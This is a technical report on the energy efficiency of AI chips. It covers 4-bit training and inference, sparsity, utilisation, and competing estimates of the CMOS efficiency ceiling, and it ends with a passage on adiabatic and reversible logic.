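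With such methods, NVIDIA has trained large models mostly in NVFP4. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), its researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed close to that of an FP8 run but diverged slightly late in training. Accuracy was comparable on most benchmarks, and the researchers suspected that a lower score on one coding test was due to noise.

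The penalty appears to be smaller in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a loss less than 1 percent higher than with 16-bit training for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, and less than 0.6 percent higher for one that uses 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average gap below 0.4 percent for a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them used per token. NVIDIA measured this gap by switching to 16-bit numbers at three points in the 20-trillion-token run and continuing for 74 billion tokens each time, not by training a second model entirely in 16 bits. Such a short stretch might not recover everything lost in 4-bit training, so the true gap could be larger. When the run later became unstable, switching to 16 bits did not help, which suggests that the 4-bit format did not cause the instability.

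A slightly higher loss may not matter in practice. While training *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but accuracy on tasks did not, so NVIDIA kept the 4-bit version.

### Where 4-bit training fails

None of these models used 4 bits throughout. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* Their model, with 8 billion parameters, trained normally at first, then diverged after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 percent of its layers in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range, the same model finished 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 percent above that of a 16-bit run. A close variant of the recipe had worked entirely in 4 bits in earlier tests, but those used small models and short runs. The team also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until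 well past 150 billion tokens, so success in short tests is weak evidence.

Nemotron 3 Ultra also kept the last 15 percent of its network in higher precision, along with several other parts. These exceptions are expensive. If 15 percent of the arithmetic runs in FP16 and the rest in FP4, Rubin's peak gain over FP16 alone is

1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 8.75) = 4.0,

less than half of the full 8.75 and slightly below the 4.4 that Rubin would gain by running everything in FP8. If the sensitive layers could run in FP8, the gain would rise to 7.6. A small amount of high-precision work can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a narrow format.

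### Running models in 4 bits and below

Finished models still work well at 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of a model on several benchmarks. Both versions solved 52.2 percent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 76.5 to 75.4 percent with the 4-bit version. The largest loss was on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, from 24.4 to 22.1 percent. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the 4-bit version scored 1.9 points higher. Coarser numbers are unlikely to improve a model, so differences of about two points may be noise. Only the Terminal-Bench difference, at 2.3 points, is slightly larger.

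The 4-bit version also reached these scores without a large increase in answer length, which would have cancelled some of the energy saved per operation. It used 9 percent fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench and 9 percent more on the multilingual version of SWE-Bench.

There is much less evidence for going below 4 bits. Dally expects future chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits", but he gave no results and said the next step would be harder than the earlier ones. He pointed out that arithmetic coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. This would save energy in memory and wires, but a chip still has to decode the numbers before it can multiply them. Epoch AI sees little or no room for narrower formats.

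Another option is to keep 4 bits but use a logarithmic format, in which each value is a fixed percentage larger than the last. The worst rounding error is 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for a similar 4-bit floating-point format and 33 percent for integers. The chip can multiply numbers by adding their logarithms. Adding the numbers themselves is harder because the chip has to convert them out of logarithmic form first, but Dally proposes sorting the products into a few groups and converting only the group totals.

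### Skipping the zeros

Many of the weights in a neural network are close to zero, and Dally and a colleague showed about a decade ago that most of the connections can be removed without reducing accuracy. Saving energy by doing so is harder. SCNN, an experimental NVIDIA chip, multiplied only the non-zero numbers and then sorted the results into the right places. Dally now calls this design almost exactly the wrong approach, because the products have more bits than the inputs and scattering them across memory took a lot of energy.

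The 2:4 format avoids the sorting by forcing the zeros into a regular pattern. Developers train the network normally, then set the two least important weights in each group of four to zero and retrain the rest to compensate. The chip stores only the remaining weights and their positions, and uses the positions to select the matching inputs. In principle this doubles the speed for the same energy.

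2:4 sparsity requires additional training and restricts which weights can be removed. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, no one uses it in practice. The format also saves less memory as numbers become narrower. Four 16-bit weights take up 64 bits, while keeping two of them, each with a 2-bit position, takes 36, a saving of 44 percent. With 4-bit weights, the total falls from 16 bits to 12, a saving of 25 percent. On NVIDIA's Rubin, the advertised gain from sparsity in FP4 has shrunk from a factor of 2 to 50 ÷ 35 = 1.4.

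Sparsity could save more energy if chips could skip more than two zeros in every four weights, or skip zeros in the inputs as well as the weights. Dally lists both as future directions.

### Fixed-function chips

A chip that performs only one task can work without instructions, which saves much of the energy an ordinary processor uses. Dally cites a simple ARM processor that uses 250 pJ per instruction, nearly 8,000 times the 0.032 pJ needed for a 16-bit addition itself. One specialised design, Darwin, sped up a step in genome assembly by as much as 15,000 times.

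AI chips have already captured most of this gain through their matrix instructions. NVIDIA's experimental 4-bit accelerator would use about 24 fJ per operation at 0.7 V. Rubin uses 51 fJ at 1,800 W, but that includes its main memory, which the experimental chip lacks. If memory takes 30 to 66 percent of Rubin's power, everything else uses 18 to 36 fJ per operation. The experimental chip would then be somewhere between 1.5 times more efficient than Rubin without its memory and 1.3 times less efficient. The comparison is rough, because half the accelerator's inputs were zero and it used an older manufacturing process, but it shows little sign of a large untapped gain.

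In another of NVIDIA's accelerators, arithmetic took 47 percent of the energy, and buffers and data movement took the rest. Even if buffers and data movement used no energy, efficiency would rise by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.47 = 2.1.

A specialised chip can also become outdated when AI methods change. Dally cites DeepSeek-V3, which used a different form of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. A chip with the older method built into its circuits could not have made full use of the new one. Designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, so a company cannot design a new one for every change. Dally sees little benefit in hard-wiring such details, because a general matrix instruction already removes most of the overhead.

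### Utilisation

To find a chip's utilisation, divide the FLOP/s that the model requires by the chip's peak. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 6e11 FLOP per token. If each H100 in a training run processes 330 tokens per second, it does 2.0e14 FLOP/s of useful work, and its utilisation in FP16 is

2.0e14 ÷ 9.89e14 = 20 percent.

Utilisation depends on which peak rating is used. The same run would have a utilisation of 10 percent if measured against the H100's FP8 rating or its sparse FP16 rating, both of which are twice as high.

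Real systems fall far short of their peak performance. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises an essay by Dan Fu, the company's head of kernels research, puts typical utilisation at about 20 percent for leading training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. In inference, utilisation is often below 10 percent. Limited memory bandwidth makes low utilisation unavoidable when a chip generates text for a few users at a time.

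Better software can recover some of this loss on the same hardware. Dally says NVIDIA's programmers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on the MLPerf benchmarks within six months of its first results. NVIDIA claims up to a fivefold gain in four months on its GB200 systems for applications that need quick responses.

But utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, so a system at 20 percent can improve at most fivefold, and one at 5 percent at most 20-fold. Halving the energy per operation, by contrast, does not rule out halving it again later. Higher utilisation brings a chip closer to its rated FLOP/J but does not raise the rating, so it also leaves the CMOS ceiling unchanged.

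Raising utilisation could increase speed by a larger factor than it reduces energy per operation, because a chip draws less power while it waits. Adiletta and colleagues measured H100s drawing 34 percent of their rated power while generating text. At an assumed utilisation of 5 percent, each operation would then take 0.34 ÷ 0.05 = 6.8 times as much energy as at peak. Perfect utilisation would therefore increase speed by a factor of 20 but reduce energy per operation by a factor of only 6.8.

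New chips and formats can also push utilisation back down. Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 doubles Rubin's peak speed but reduces the data by a factor of only 8 ÷ 4.5 = 1.8. A program limited by memory would run at most 1.8 times faster, so its utilisation would fall from, say, 20 percent to about 18 percent.

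## Estimates of the CMOS ceiling compared

The two most detailed estimates of how efficient conventional CMOS can become look far apart. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling at 207 times the efficiency of an H100, while Frank and Edwards expect a gain of 2 to 12 times by the mid-2030s. Most of the gap comes from three assumptions about supply voltage and wires, and the rest comes from differences in what each estimate counts.

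### A model with two terms

Ho and colleagues add the energy of the transistors that switch during one operation to the energy of the wires those transistors charge:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy of one switch, N the number of switches in a 4-bit operation, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of wire per switch, and V the supply voltage. N appears in both terms because every switch in the model charges one wire. The ceiling in FLOP/J is 1 ÷ E.

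| Parameter | Range | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | lowest published minimum | just above the highest published minimum |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | bare multiplier, a tenth of it switching | ten times the transistors, nearly all switching |
| C | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F/m | a tenfold improvement | today's 2 pF/cm |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | 5 × the smallest conceivable transistor | 5 × the industry roadmap's gate pitch for 2037 |
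| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | just below the minimum-energy voltage | the industry roadmap's projection |

The range for N starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in it, reduce this to 300 because designers can often merge gates, and assume that a tenth of them switch at a time. The high end allows for control circuits, which they estimate from the H100. That chip has 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve FP16, that leaves about 49,000 per operation, compared with about 16 × 300 = 4,800 for a bare 16-bit multiplier.

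If a tenth of its transistors are active, the H100 switches 14,800 of them per FP16 operation. Dividing by 16 gives about 925 for an FP4 operation, so today's chips already fall within the range. A chip at the range's geometric midpoint, 300, would need about a third as many switches.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 charges about 240 nm of wire per switch. That is five times the 48 nm gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) of the manufacturing generation they use for comparison. Their calculation assumes a 1 V supply, and at 0.7 V it would give 490 nm. It also attributes the chip's entire 700 W to these wires. If half of that power goes elsewhere, the length falls back to about 240 nm, so the two simplifications roughly cancel.

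Ho and colleagues then draw random combinations of parameter values from the ranges. The draws are log-uniform, so a parameter is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. They also add random correlations to allow for unknown links between parameters. The resulting ceilings have a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FP4 operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

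The one-standard-deviation range is 9.4e14 to 2.4e16 FP4/J, or 41 to 1,040 times the H100. Ho and colleagues round this to "50 to 1000x" in their summary on Epoch AI's website, so that range covers only about two-thirds of the probability in their model.

N contributes about two-thirds of the variance. A log-uniform range that covers w orders of magnitude has a standard deviation of w ÷ √12. N's range covers two, so its standard deviation is 2 ÷ 3.46 = 0.58 and its variance is 0.33, out of a total of 0.49. Circuit design is therefore a larger source of uncertainty in the model than the physics of switches and wires.

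### The model at mid-range values

The geometric midpoints are Q = 1.7e-19 J, N = 300, C = 6.3e-11 F/m, L = 49 nm and V = 0.245 V. With these values, the two terms are almost equal:

- Switches: 1.7e-19 × 300 = 5.2e-17 J
- Wires: 6.3e-11 × 49e-9 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5e-17 J

The total is 1.07e-16 J, which gives a ceiling of 9.3e15 FP4/J, twice the published figure. Random sampling lowers the ceiling because the larger energy term dominates each sum. For example, if the switches always use 1 unit of energy and the wires use 10 units in half the draws and 0.1 in the other half, each has a geometric mean of 1 unit. Adding those means gives 2 units, but the totals in the draws are 11 and 1.1 units, which have a geometric mean of 3.5. The ceiling is therefore lower by a factor of 1.7.

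One printed bound appears to be wrong. Ho and colleagues list 1.3e18 FLOP/J as the highest efficiency that wires alone would allow, but their most favourable inputs give

1 ÷ (2e-11 × 12.5e-9 × 30 × 0.1²) = 1.3e19.

The paper uses a rounded 1e19 elsewhere, so the table probably has the wrong exponent. The lower bound is off by less. The table lists 1.5e13, but calculating it from the inputs gives 2.4e13. If the sampling used the stated ranges, neither error affects the central estimate.

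The midpoints also show where the 207-fold gain comes from. The H100 averages 48 attojoules (aJ) per switch, including wires, while the model's midpoint is 0.17 + 0.18 = 0.36 aJ, about 134 times less. Cutting the number of switches from 925 to 300 multiplies the gain by 3.1, to about 410-fold, and the sampling halves that to 207-fold.

### What the premises leave out

The model counts only wires inside the arithmetic unit. At its midpoint values, charging and discharging a micrometre of wire takes

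6.3e-11 × 1e-6 × 0.245² = 3.8e-18 J,

or 3.8 aJ. A 4-bit multiplication and addition count as two operations and take in two 4-bit numbers, so each operation needs 4 bits of input. Moving those bits 7 micrometres would take 4 × 7 × 3.8 = 106 aJ, as much as the operation itself. With random data, which uses a quarter of the full-cycle energy, the distance is 28 micrometres.

This is a severe restriction, but a good design could meet it. At the H100's density, a circuit of 3,000 transistors is about 5.5 micrometres wide, and most bits in a systolic array would travel about that far. A design that fetched its numbers from a buffer half a millimetre away could not come near the ceiling.

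Leaving out main memory matters much more. The table adds the energy needed to read from HBM, 54 pJ per byte at the higher published estimate, to the 0.21 fJ that an operation takes at the central ceiling. For each level of reuse, it also gives the on-chip memory that a matrix multiplication needs to hold its running totals.

| Operations per byte | Memory for running totals | Ceiling with today's HBM | Ceiling with memory ten times better |
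|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (Rubin's threshold) | 2.6 MB | 3.0e13 FP4/J | 2.8e14 FP4/J |
| 10,000 | 100 MB | 1.8e14 FP4/J | 1.3e15 FP4/J |
| 100,000 | 10 GB | 1.3e15 FP4/J | 3.7e15 FP4/J |

If a chip's arithmetic reached the central ceiling but it still used today's HBM, with as much data reuse as Rubin needs to run at full speed, the whole chip would be only about 1.5 times as efficient as Rubin. If HBM uses 3.05 pJ per bit, the lower of the published estimates, it would be 3.4 times as efficient. The ceiling of 4.7e15 therefore applies to an arithmetic circuit that rarely accesses main memory.

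The third premise, that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, affects only the conversion to other formats. On Rubin, FP4 is 8.75 times as fast as FP16, not 16 times as the square rule implies. With Rubin's ratio, the FP16 ceiling would be 5.4e14 FLOP/J instead of 2.9e14, or 380 times the H100's efficiency instead of 207. The square rule is therefore a cautious choice for FP16.

Other omissions are small. The reference circuit multiplies but doesn't add. A 4-bit integer multiplication and addition together need 213 gates, or 107 per operation, 27 percent more than the multiplier's 84. Ho and colleagues also leave out the brief current that flows from supply to ground while a gate switches, which they think increases energy use by at most a factor of 1.5.

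Ho and colleagues describe their work as a first pass and aim for accuracy within an order of magnitude. They cite an earlier estimate that 2005 technology could reach about 1e10 FLOP/J in 64-bit arithmetic. The supercomputer Frontier, which uses much newer chips, sustained five times that in 2022. Ho and colleagues say it is hard to judge whether later progress contradicts the earlier estimate, because that estimate had no uncertainty range.

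### Two-fold on the roadmap, eight-fold to thermal noise

Frank and Edwards start from the gates that the industry plans to build. They find about a 2-fold improvement left on the 2022 roadmap, and perhaps another 4-fold before thermal noise becomes a problem, or 8-fold in total. Elsewhere in the same talk they say the limit is about 10-fold away, and their conclusion gives 2- to 12-fold. The wider range depends on how far chips can run below their standard voltage:

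| Conventional logic | Energy per switching event | Gain over 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 devices, standard voltage | 490 aJ | 1 |
| End-of-roadmap devices, standard voltage | 240 aJ | 2.03 |
| End-of-roadmap devices, 0.245 V | 40 aJ | 12 |
| End-of-roadmap devices, best voltage at very low power | 9.8 aJ | 50 |

Frank and Edwards do not consider the last row realistic. Reaching it would push the energy in a transistor's channel far into what they call the "thermal noise danger zone", and the gates would be so slow that a chip would need hundreds of times as much silicon.

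The roadmap's pessimism is not new. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), an earlier edition of the same chapter, set a target of at least 30 percent less energy per switch with each manufacturing generation but projected an average of only 11 percent. Over the five steps between its six generations, from 2020 to 2034, that gives

1 ÷ 0.89⁵ = 1.8-fold,

whereas the target would have given 5.9-fold. The chapter blames the slow decline of voltage and capacitance, and it expects the shrinking of a chip's basic dimensions to level off around 2028. Most of the remaining saving comes from building gates with fewer fins, which makes the gates smaller and the wires shorter.

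The roadmap's later editions do not give more optimistic projections. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), the 2023 edition projects 0.40 fJ per switching event from 2028, and the 2024 edition projects 0.33 fJ from 2033, both at 0.60 V. The newer figure is 18 percent lower but applies five years later. Both exceed Frank and Edwards's figure of 240 aJ (0.24 fJ), perhaps because Frank and Edwards used the roadmap's high-density gates.

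These energies are several times the H100's average of 48 aJ because the 2020 roadmap models a large inverter that drives a wire and three more inverters of the same size, while the H100 figure is an average over individual transistors. With 0.33 fJ per switch and 300 switches per operation, a chip would reach only 1e13 FP4/J, about half of what Rubin already achieves. The roadmap's relative gains are therefore more useful here than its absolute energies.

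Current manufacturing is doing somewhat better than the roadmap's average. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC's N2 generation uses 24 to 35 percent less power than N3E, a version of the previous generation. Five such steps would give a 4- to 9-fold gain. But N2 replaces fins with nanosheets, thin horizontal channels that the gate surrounds completely, and manufacturers can make that change only once.

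Rubin shows that chips can gain more in energy efficiency than the limit on gates alone would allow. Its 3.4-fold gain over the H100 in FP8 already exceeds the 2-fold gain the roadmap projects for gates by 2037, so part of it must come from design. In FP16, Rubin's gain was only 1.6-fold.

Frank and Edwards also suggest a limit for whole operations. They estimate that the human brain uses 28.6 fJ each time a synapse fires (20 W ÷ 700 trillion firings per second), and judge that the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic is about the same energy per operation. That would be 3.5e13 FP8/J, only 3.6 times Rubin's efficiency and about 1/34 of the FP8 ceiling of Ho and colleagues. But this estimate assumes that the circuits around each gate keep their present proportions.

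### Why the two estimates differ

An 8-fold improvement would bring the H100's 48 aJ per switch down to 6 aJ. The midpoint of Ho and colleagues' model is 0.36 aJ, 17 times lower. Frank and Edwards apply the noise limit to the channel of a single transistor, then multiply by 30 to 40 to account for the rest of the circuit. Ho and colleagues apply the limit to the whole switch and add a short wire, which only doubles the energy. The first overhead is 15 to 20 times the second, which would explain the gap.

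Giving the Epoch model the roadmap's own values brings the two estimates much closer. Take a supply voltage of 0.6 V, wires of 190 nm at 2 pF/cm, 300 switches, and the highest energy per switch in the range:

- Wires: 2e-10 × 190e-9 × 300 × 0.6² = 4.1e-15 J
- Switches: 1e-18 × 300 = 3e-16 J

The total is 4.4e-15 J per FP4 operation, so the ceiling is 2.3e14 FP4/J, about 12 times Rubin's 1.9e13 at 1,800 W. Only part of this gain comes from better devices. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 V to 0.6 V contributes a factor of 1.36, and shrinking the gate pitch from 48 to 38 nm contributes 1.26. Together they give a 1.7-fold gain, close to the 2-fold gain that Frank and Edwards read from the roadmap.

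If Rubin needs as many switches per operation as the H100, reducing them from 925 to 300 gives another factor of 3.1. The remaining factor of 2.2 is about what we would expect from leaving out memory, which uses 30 to 66 percent of Rubin's power. A chip that followed the roadmap but still needed 925 switches per operation would be only about 4 times as efficient as Rubin, even without counting the power its memory uses.

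The two estimates are therefore roughly the same for the devices on the roadmap. They differ on whether voltage, capacitance and wire length can improve beyond the roadmap's projections. The next table shows the effect of changing these one at a time to Ho and colleagues' midpoints.

| Values used | Ceiling (FP4/J) | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap values | 2.3e14 | 12 |
| Capacitance 0.63 pF/cm | 6.3e14 | 32 |
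| Wire length 49 nm | 7.4e14 | 38 |
| Supply voltage 0.245 V | 1.0e15 | 52 |
| All three, and 0.17 aJ per switch | 9.3e15 | 480 |
| Published estimate, from random sampling | 4.7e15 | 240 |

The industry roadmap's values for voltage, capacitance and wire length are all at the least favourable end of the ranges in Ho and colleagues' model. They give a ceiling of 2.3e14, which is 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 1.9 standard deviations, below the model's central estimate. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the model gives a 3 percent chance that the true ceiling is that low. Setting the ranges this way is defensible, because a roadmap describes what manufacturers plan to build within 15 years and a ceiling should allow for what they might build later.

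A lower voltage has the best support of the three changes. Frank and Edwards include 0.245 V in their upper figure of 12-fold, and the energy-saving calculation for logic gates also puts the best voltage near 0.2 V. But according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, running below 0.3 V at an acceptable speed will take a "revolutionary new transistor". Suman Datta and his co-authors put the lower limit on voltage above 0.5 V, but the model gives that only about a 10 percent chance. At 0.5 V, with roadmap values for everything else, the ceiling is 16 times Rubin's efficiency.

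Lower capacitance has weaker support, because capacitance per centimetre hasn't improved for well over a decade. Shorter wires look hardest to achieve. If the average wire is five gate pitches long, a length of 49 nm implies a pitch of less than 10 nm. Semiconductor Digest describes laboratory transistors from Intel with gates 6 nm long, but their pitch is 45 nm because the contacts and insulation around each gate also take up room. Stacking layers of transistors could shorten wires without a smaller pitch, and the 2020 roadmap projects some stacking after 2031.

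On this evidence, a ceiling of about 50 times Rubin's FP4 efficiency seems easier to defend than one of 240 times. The lower figure assumes that, of the three factors, only voltage improves more than the roadmap projects. Reaching even 50 times would require a third as many switches per operation as in today's chips, very cheap silicon or a better transistor, and memory that uses almost no energy.

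### Other estimates since 2022

Many later estimates depend on the one by Ho and colleagues, so agreement among them adds no evidence about the physical limits. Forethought uses their 200-fold gain as its estimate for the current paradigm. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their 4-bit ceiling, rounded to 5e15 FLOP/J, and places 1.6e14 and 1e17 FLOP/J two standard deviations away.

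*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also cites Ho and colleagues but puts the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 fJ per operation. That is 470 times Ho and colleagues' figure for FP4 and about 30 times their figure for FP16. The 100 fJ figure cannot be a minimum for narrow formats, because Rubin already uses 51 fJ per FP4 operation and NVIDIA's experimental 4-bit accelerator used about 10 fJ.

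An estimate for single switches comes closer to the Epoch model. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the floor for error-free logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, per switching event, and notes that neural networks could tolerate less. With 300 switches per operation, 0.4 aJ gives

1 ÷ (300 × 0.4e-18) = 8.3e15 FP4/J.

This estimate is close to the 9.3e15 at the midpoint of the Epoch model, but it includes no separate term for the energy used by wires. The paper also estimates that a digital multiplication and addition uses 0.1 to 5 pJ in logic alone, which shows how much more energy present circuits use than the minimum.

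*Industry perspective* (Frank and Edwards, 2025) again argues that public roadmaps show diminishing returns in gate efficiency. Both works by Frank and Edwards advocate adiabatic logic, which gives them a reason to stress how little room conventional logic has to improve. But their 2-fold figure comes from the industry's roadmap, and the 2020 edition independently implies almost the same figure.

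The US Department of Energy has pledged a much larger gain in the efficiency of microelectronics, 1,000-fold over two decades, or one doubling every two years. *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024), a draft plan for reaching it, covers everything from devices to software. Kaarsberg and Shankar expect no single technology to deliver the whole gain. The 1,000-fold figure is a target for whole systems, so it doesn't conflict with a much lower ceiling for conventional chips.

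Epoch AI's 2022 forecast is about GPU speed, with a plateau at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. In the forecast, transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 nm, with a median date of 2030, and the number of cores stops growing about three years later.

Converting the predicted speed into an efficiency requires an assumption about power. A chip that reached 1e15 FLOP/s at Rubin's 1,800 W would be 7.7 times as efficient as Rubin in the same format. The square rule puts the ceiling of Ho and colleagues at 4.7e15 ÷ 64 = 7.3e13 FLOP/J in 32-bit arithmetic. A chip at that ceiling would need only 14 W for the same speed, so the forecast is compatible with either ceiling.

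### From Rubin to the Landauer limit

Assuming that Rubin draws 1,800 W, its headroom to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues is 240-fold in FP4 and 130-fold in FP16. If the chip needs 2,300 W to reach its peak speeds, the headroom rises to about 310-fold and 170-fold. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that Rubin is not strictly more efficient than the previous generation, since power per chip rose from about 1 kW to between 1.8 and 2.3 kW. It estimates that real systems running AI models achieve 1e12 to 1e13 FLOP/J after accounting for memory and networking. Headroom measured from those figures would be larger, but part of it would come from better utilisation.

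The distance to the Landauer limit depends on how many bits an operation erases. By Forethought's count, a 4-bit operation erases about 5 bits, half as many as an 8-bit one, so the limit is 3.5e20 bit erasures per joule ÷ 5 = 7e19 FP4/J. The table's figures for Frank and Edwards are Rubin's efficiency multiplied by their factors. These figures are generous because Rubin is newer than the 2022 devices the factors start from.

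| Efficiency level | FP4/J | Multiple of Rubin | Orders of magnitude below Landauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 1.9e13 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Frank and Edwards, 2-fold | 3.9e13 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Frank and Edwards, 8-fold | 1.6e14 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Epoch model, roadmap values | 2.3e14 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation below | 9.4e14 | 48 | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 4.7e15 | 240 | 4.2 |
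| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation above | 2.4e16 | 1,200 | 3.5 |

Frank and Edwards's upper estimate, a 12-fold gain, would fall on the same row as the Epoch model with roadmap values, but this is a coincidence. Their gain combines better devices with a much lower voltage, while the Epoch model's gain comes largely from fewer switches and from leaving out memory.

At the central ceiling, a chip would still use about 15,000 times the minimum energy for its erasures. Four factors make up this gap:

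- Ordinary gates overwrite about 107 bits per operation instead of 5, a factor of 21.
- A reliable switch and its wire use 0.36 aJ instead of 2.9e-21 J, a factor of 125.
- The model has 300 switches per operation instead of 107, a factor of 2.8.
- The random sampling gives a ceiling half as high as the midpoint values do, a factor of 2.

The first two factors account for 3.4 of the 4.2 orders of magnitude. Both result from how conventional gates work, so smaller transistors would not remove either.

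## Designs outside the conventional CMOS ceiling

The ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate covers only digital chips that turn the energy of each switched node into heat and keep memory separate from logic. Adiabatic CMOS uses ordinary transistors but returns most of each node's energy to the power supply. Ho and colleagues left it out because it would require a substantial redesign of the chip to control differences in signal delay. Analogue in-memory computing does arithmetic with electric currents inside the memory, optical computing does it with light, and superconducting logic replaces the transistors with devices that work near absolute zero.

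### Charging a node slowly

A conventional gate turns ½CV² into heat because the full supply voltage V appears across the transistor when switching begins. An adiabatic gate uses a supply whose voltage rises gradually. The output voltage follows closely, so the charge crosses only a small voltage difference and loses little energy.

A steady ramp of duration T delivers the charge CV as a constant current of CV ÷ T. In a transistor with resistance R, this produces heat of

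(CV ÷ T)² × R × T = (RC ÷ T) × CV².

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the same formula, which holds when the ramp lasts much longer than RC, the node's natural charging time. A ramp of 10 RC loses 0.1 CV², a fifth of the conventional loss, and a ramp of 100 RC loses a fiftieth of the conventional loss. The supply voltage falls just as gradually to empty the node, and the charge flows back to the supply.

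Slower ramps would save energy without limit if transistors did not leak. Leakage loss grows in proportion to T, so at some ramp time the total reaches a minimum. If a transistor conducts r times better when on than when off, the share of CV² lost per ramp is roughly

RC ÷ T + T ÷ (r × RC).

The two terms are equal at T = √r × RC, where the total loss is 2 ÷ √r. With a ratio of a million, the best ramp lasts 1,000 RC and loses 0.2 percent of CV², 250 times less than abrupt switching. With a ratio of 10,000, the best possible gain is only 25-fold. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) derives the same square-root relation. Reducing leakage 100-fold therefore improves the best efficiency only tenfold, and the circuit must run ten times slower to get that benefit.

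The slowdown is large. An average H100 node has a capacitance of about 1e-16 farads. With an illustrative resistance of 10,000 ohms, the RC is 1 picosecond and the best ramp is 1 nanosecond. A clock cycle needs several ramps, because each stage must hold its value while the next one reads it. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) describes a design with eight ramps per cycle, down from 24 in an earlier design. With eight 1-nanosecond ramps per cycle, the clock would run at 125 MHz, compared with 1.83 GHz for the H100.

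### Why the logic has to be reversible

A circuit can discharge a node gradually only if it first brings the supply to the node's voltage, which depends on whether the node holds a 1 or a 0. An ordinary gate overwrites its output without using the old value, and if the supply and node voltages don't match, charge flows abruptly through the transistor, as in a conventional chip.

Thornton points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit dissipates a full CV², far more than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. If an otherwise perfect circuit erased one node in 50, it would still use at least one-fiftieth as much energy as a conventional one. A circuit can avoid erasures by keeping enough information to reverse its steps, as in Bennett's scheme, but this requires extra gates and wires.

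Most adiabatic designs also carry each signal and its inverse on separate wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They charge nodes on every cycle, even when the data haven't changed, whereas a conventional node uses energy only when it switches, typically in one cycle out of ten. An adiabatic node that loses 1 percent as much energy per charge would therefore be only about 10 times as efficient as a conventional one, rather than 100. The penalty is smaller in dense arithmetic arrays, whose nodes switch more often.

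### A supply that takes the charge back

Ramping the voltage slowly saves no energy if the power supply dissipates it instead. A circuit that made the ramp by throttling a constant-voltage supply would still draw the charge CV at the full voltage V, and the heat would appear in the supply. It also could not reuse the returning charge.

Designers therefore use a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor and the capacitance of the logic, as a pendulum's energy moves between height and speed. The supply only has to replace the energy lost in each cycle, but these losses still limit the design's efficiency. If the logic lost one part in 400 of the stored energy per cycle and the resonator lost one part in 100, the total loss would be one part in 80.

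A simple resonator produces a sine wave, but many adiabatic circuits need a voltage that ramps up, holds steady, ramps down and holds again. Frank and Edwards describe a design from Sandia National Laboratories that approximates this shape by adding six sine waves from linked resonators. In simulations with a simple load, it reached a quality factor (a measure of how little energy a resonator loses) of about 3,000. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a different resonant circuit, including the resistors that damp unwanted oscillations, and finds that about 97% of the energy is recovered for the next cycle.

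### A 400-fold gain on paper

Frank and Edwards applied a simple model of adiabatic switching to the transistors the industry's roadmap projects for 2037. At 0.245 V, each switching event would release 0.099 attojoules (aJ), about 24 kT. That is less than the 64 kT a reliable conventional switch needs, because the circuit recovers most of each signal's energy.

The size of the gain depends on the conventional circuit used for comparison:

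- At the same 0.245 V, conventional logic uses 40 aJ, about 405 times as much.
- At the best voltage for very low power, it uses 9.8 aJ, about 100 times as much.
- At the standard voltage, it uses 240 aJ, about 2,400 times as much.

The 100-fold figure compares each technology at its own best voltage, but Frank and Edwards do not consider the conventional circuit realistic at that voltage. The 405-fold figure avoids this problem.

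All three comparisons assume a power density of 0.01 W/cm², compared with 86 W/cm² for the H100. Adiabatic logic loses less of its speed at such low power. Its energy per switch rises with speed, so its power rises with the square of speed, and cutting power 100-fold slows it only tenfold. At 0.01 W/cm² it would perform

0.01 ÷ 9.9e-20 = 1.0e17 switching events per second per square centimetre.

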